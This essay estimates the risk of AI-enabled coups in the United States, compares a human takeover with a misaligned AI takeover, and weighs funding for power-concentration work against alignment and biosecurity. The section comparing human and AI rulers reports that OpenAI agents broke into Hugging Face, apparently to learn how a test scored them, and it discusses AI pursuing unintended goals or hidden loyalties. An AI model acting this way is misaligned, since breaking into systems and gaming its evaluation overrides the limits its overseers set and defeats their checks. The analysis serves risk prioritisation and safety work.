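### Multiplying the steps of a coup

Breaking the coup route into steps makes it easier to see why people disagree about it. The inputs below are illustrative. They apply to the United States over the next 30 years, and each is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

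| Step | Sceptical | Worried | Worried ÷ sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state relies on highly capable AI | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Someone attempts to seize power with it | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| The attempt succeeds | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| The result is global and permanent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All four | 0.018% | 3.5% | 194 |

Some evidence supports both values in the first row. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of all human labour, the 50% date was 2116. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. A state could rely on AI for much of its work long before machines had replaced every worker, so the sceptical 0.3 may be a little low.

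The second row accounts for more of the gap than any other. South Korea was a mature democracy when its president attempted a coup in 2024, although a sceptic can say that even attempts are rare in such countries. Davidson worries about the United States because he expects AI to improve quickly and thinks the country barely regulates AI companies and does a poor job of constraining its president.

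The third row makes little difference. Small forces have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and in 1981 only ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. Both countries had weaker institutions than the United States, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure.

For the last row, the new regime would have to dominate other countries and stay in power. It could dominate them by outgrowing them economically. According to 80,000 Hours, its country would need to start with more than half of the world's output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. No country has more than a quarter of the world's output today. Conquest or a decisive lead in weapons might be quicker, but other nuclear powers would try to prevent both. A value of 0.5 therefore seems hard to defend without assuming that AI gives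 one country an enormous lead.

Changing only the second input, the chance of an attempt, from 0.02 to 0.2 raises the sceptic's answer from 0.018% to 0.18%. Changing only the last input, permanence, raises it to 0.09%. Changing both raises it to 0.9%, while changing only the other two inputs raises it to 0.07%. Two people who disagree about the total would therefore do better to argue about whether leaders would try and whether rivals could stop them than about how soon armies will automate. This depends on the ranges chosen. For someone who put the chance of an attempt between 0.1 and 0.2, permanence would matter most.

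The pessimistic inputs for the first three steps multiply to 7%, close to the eight percentage points that AI adds in Davidson's estimate. Anyone who accepts his estimate is therefore already near the pessimistic end for those steps and only has to estimate the last one, the chance of global permanence. His eight points become 0.8 if that chance is 0.1, and 4 if it is 0.5.

Suppose that contract terms across all suppliers could together remove 1% of the sceptic's risk or 10% of the worried person's risk. The benefit would be 0.00018 percentage points (about one chance in 560,000) on the sceptic's estimate and 0.35 percentage points (about one in 290) on the worried person's. The higher figure looks optimistic after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, unless a law backs the terms. A clause in one company's agreement would achieve only a fraction of either benefit.

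People who don't know which inputs to believe should weight both columns by how likely they think each is to be right. If someone gives the sceptical column a 90% chance and the worried column 10%, their overall estimate is about 0.37% (0.9 × 0.018% + 0.1 × 3.5%), or about twenty times the sceptical figure. Almost all of that estimate comes from the column they think is probably wrong. But anyone could inflate any risk this way by inventing a frightening column, so even the 10% needs a reason.

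The total covers only coups in one country. It leaves out a surveillance state that grows slowly, a war, and a loss of control.

Davidson suggests several things to watch that could show whether the inputs are rising:

- how far the best AI companies are ahead of their competitors and of freely available models
- whether companies share their strongest systems with several parties and branches of government
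- how much of the army and the civil service AI has replaced, and what stops those systems from helping someone break the law
- whether Congress and the courts can see who is using AI to design weapons
- the usual measures of free elections, press freedom and government surveillance

None of these is enough by itself to estimate a probability. But if the government automated its forces while Congress could no longer see how it used them, the sceptical estimate of the probability of an attempt would be harder to defend.

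### Would a human ruler be worse than a misaligned AI?

The scale of the problem also depends on how bad the outcome would be. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a note he labels rough research, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a person who took over the world would be worse than an AI that did.

He first compares the average AI with the average person. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can monitor them constantly during training, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. The right comparison, though, is between an AI and a person who would seize power, since most AI systems and most people never will. Something must have gone badly wrong in the training of an AI that takes over, but it may only have failed to learn to accept human control, and might still care about what its developers wanted it to care about.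 A person who takes over is likely to be unusually ruthless, and may be vengeful or enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely in an AI. The AI would also have to be extremely capable, so it might avoid some disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could avoid them too by taking an AI's advice.

Davidson raises a serious objection to his own view. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward it for getting results, with no person checking whether it behaved decently. A system trained mostly this way might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth almost nothing to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test was scoring them. Their behavior fits this worry better than it fits his picture of kind and honest assistants.

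In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, one reader objected that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, a system meant to recognise tumours in photographs learned to recognise rulers instead. People could work out what had happened in that case, but the goals of a much more complex system might make no sense to anyone. The reader also argued that AI is much more likely than people to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, while an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

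Another reader replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test what people would do with it. Hitler needed millions of helpers, this reader argued, and might have killed more than 95% of humanity if machines could have replaced all of them. The first reader thought that even this would be very different from extinction, because the survivors might one day build something better. But if the regime were permanent, the survivors would have no such hope. Some readers thought that extreme and endless suffering would be worse than extinction.

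A third objection is that the answer depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is fairly easy, an AI that takes over probably still has mostly decent values, but if it is hard, its values could be anything and Davidson's argument fails.

Another argument for human rule, which 80,000 Hours notes, is that a completely secure dictator would have less reason to torture opponents or ban free speech, and might let everyone share in the wealth that AI produces. But the people living under him would depend entirely on his goodwill. The regime might also preserve its founders' moral mistakes forever, as if the Romans had been able to make their views on slavery permanent. In the interview, Davidson adds that rule by ten people would be considerably better than rule by one, since they would have to compromise with each other and are less likely all to be psychopaths.

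The comparison between AI takeover and human takeover seems too uncertain to settle, but it often doesn't need settling, because audits that can find an AI's hidden loyalty to a chief executive may also find goals that nobody intended. The comparison matters more when reducing one risk could increase the other. For example, training a military AI to obey its commander in everything could make the AI less likely to take over but the commander more likely to. Davidson's argument is a good reason not to assume that trade-off is safe, even for someone who thinks a human ruler would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

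### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The size of a risk is only one factor in deciding whether to prioritise it. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are large, that few people are working on, and that extra work could help solve. These criteria are usually called scale, neglectedness and tractability.

Forethought's article on government use of AI makes a strong claim about the first two: that the risk from irresponsible government deployment is "similarly important as the risk from misalignment", and that far fewer people work on it. The article explains how things could go wrong but gives no estimate to support the comparison. On Ord's figure for misaligned AI, the total risk from government deployment would have to be around 10%. The worried inputs give about a third of that for coups. The other routes might make up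 some of the difference, but the claim still needs fairly pessimistic assumptions.

80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among its core problems, along with AI systems that seek power, engineered pandemics and great power conflict. Its profile gives the problem the highest priority level but describes the research behind this rating as exploratory. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, cautions in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that it isn't a consensus view. Some people who work on the subject worry mostly about a head of state, and others about the chief executive of an AI company.

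These endorsements are not independent of one another. Hadshar also co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups with Davidson, and William MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and set up Forethought. They may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if people outside this circle, such as a group of retired generals, had reached the same conclusion.

The profile also considers a serious objection to working on the problem at all: concentrated power could reduce other risks. With only one AI developer there would be no race, and a single dominant country would have no equal to fight. Terrorists would find it harder to get the most dangerous biological tools if only one group had access to them. However, the struggle for that power could make a war or a reckless race more likely, and 80,000 Hours isn't sure whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

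On neglectedness, 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on AI-enabled power concentration, some of them part time. In September 2025 it knew of only one public grant programme on the subject, worth $4 million, although more money was available privately. Forethought's article mentions a newer call for proposals, so funding has probably grown.

The field as a whole may be fairly crowded, while very few people work on some of the most important safeguards. Civil-liberties groups have fought government surveillance for decades, and arms-control groups have campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. 80,000 Hours accepts that many people in government, law and civil society work against concentrated power in general. Civil-liberties groups know the law on government data purchases well, and a new organisation might add little to their campaign to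 change it. But hardly anyone seems to be lobbying for a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command, and neither chamber's draft of the defence bill appears to contain one.

Tractability is the hardest to judge. 80,000 Hours says so few people have tried to solve the problem that nobody yet knows what works. Almost everyone, including most of those who are powerful now, has an interest in preventing one group from taking all the power, but a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. Forethought is more optimistic because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and AI companies are still deciding how their models should behave. But it worries that civil society pressure may make little difference in secret programmes, where the danger could be greatest.

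Work on this problem can also backfire. A detailed public account of how to stage a coup might give someone the idea, and powerful people who expect others to seize control may decide to move first. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, to detailed descriptions of takeovers.

### Comparison with alignment and biosecurity

According to 80,000 Hours, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. "A few dozen" work on AI-enabled power concentration, and if that means 40, the first field is 25 times as large. A common rule of thumb is that each new person adds less as a field grows, so doubling a field of 40 helps its cause about as much as doubling a field of 1,000. By that rule, the next person makes 25 times as much difference in the smaller field.

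Suppose misalignment carries Ord's 10% risk, and the two problems are equally tractable and would end equally badly. The next person would then do more good by working on coups than on misalignment if the coup risk is above 0.4% (10% ÷ 25). The worried estimate of 3.5% is well above this threshold, and the sceptical estimate of 0.018% is far below it. The estimate of 0.37%, from the person who was 90% confident in the sceptical inputs, is just below it.

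The threshold rises a lot if other groups count. Suppose 1,000 people in civil-liberties and arms-control organisations do work that is on average a fifth as useful for preventing a coup. That adds the equivalent of 200 people, for a total of 240, and raises the threshold to about 2.4%. Only someone whose estimates are close to the worried inputs would then choose this work over alignment. The threshold is higher still for someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely than Ord did.

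Biosecurity is a more developed field. Pandemic prevention receives about $1 billion in philanthropic funding, and 80,000 Hours thinks total spending on worst-case pandemics is probably less than $10 billion. Funders can also buy useful things now, such as protective equipment, ultraviolet lights that sterilise indoor air, and laboratories that test waste water for new diseases.

Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, or 3.3%. Since $1 billion is 250 times the $4 million grant programme, a simple comparison of philanthropic money gives a threshold of about 0.013%. Even the sceptic's 0.018% is above that. But this comparison is weak evidence about biosecurity, because the $4 million figure leaves out private grants and all spending by civil-liberties groups. A donor who wants to spend $50 million well this year can be much more confident of doing so in biosecurity.

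### A funder, a policy specialist and a company employee

For a funder, the number of people in the field matters as much as the probabilities. If each person costs $200,000 a year, doubling a field of 40 would cost $8 million a year. A foundation that spends $100 million a year on existential risk could pay for that and keep 92% of its budget for alignment, biosecurity and other work. This seems sensible for any funder who isn't nearly certain of the sceptical inputs. Half the budget would be too much, because there are too few people and tested projects to spend it on.

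Forethought suggests creating a group to track government AI purchases and systematically request official records. One such request, followed by a lawsuit, got The Intercept more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts. Forethought also suggests testing tools for auditing AI in secret government work, and writing a plan for a government AI project that divides power safely, since officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan already exists.

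A policy specialist faces a different choice, because a lawyer who understands defence procurement can't easily join the 1,000 people who work on alignment research. 80,000 Hours advises most people just to keep the risk of power concentration in mind, but thinks working on it is probably the best option for anyone well placed to do so. Timing also matters. Congress created the secret FISA court in 1978, after a Senate investigation exposed years of abuses by the intelligence agencies. A specialist who has a draft clause ready when the next scandal breaks may achieve more in the following month than in the previous five years.

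An employee of an AI company may not need to change jobs to help reduce these risks. Companies are now writing documents that describe how their models should behave, and an engineer can propose test cases in which an official asks for help arresting judges or blocking a vote. An alignment researcher would probably lose more by leaving for a field with few openings than by spending a tenth of her time auditing models for hidden loyalties.

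Employees can also act together. Forethought proposes a coalition of researchers who each pledge to refuse certain kinds of work, because individual pledges would avoid the antitrust problems that an agreement between companies might cause. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists. People who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the federation in 1945, and it supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

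### If the long-run future counts for less

Someone who rejects longtermism can ignore the last row of the coup calculation, since a coup would be terrible for the people living under it even if it ended after twenty years. Without that row, the risk for the United States is 0.18% on the sceptical inputs and 7% on the worried ones. In a population of 340 million, the expected number of people living under an illegitimate regime is therefore between about 600,000 and 24 million.

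Work on these contracts competes for money with other ways to help people alive today. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that some health charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, so $8 million would save roughly 2,700 children. If the same $8 million secured contract terms that removed 1% of the sceptic's risk, about 6,000 fewer people, in expectation, would live under the regime. Since living under a dictatorship is usually much better than dying as a child, a sceptic should give the money to the health charity. If the terms removed 10% of the worried person's risk, about 2.4 million fewer people would live under the regime, in expectation, and the contract work would look much better.

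However, an official or employee already working on a contract can usually improve it without diverting money from malaria charities or other health programs. A tighter clause on bought data would also protect people's privacy straight away.
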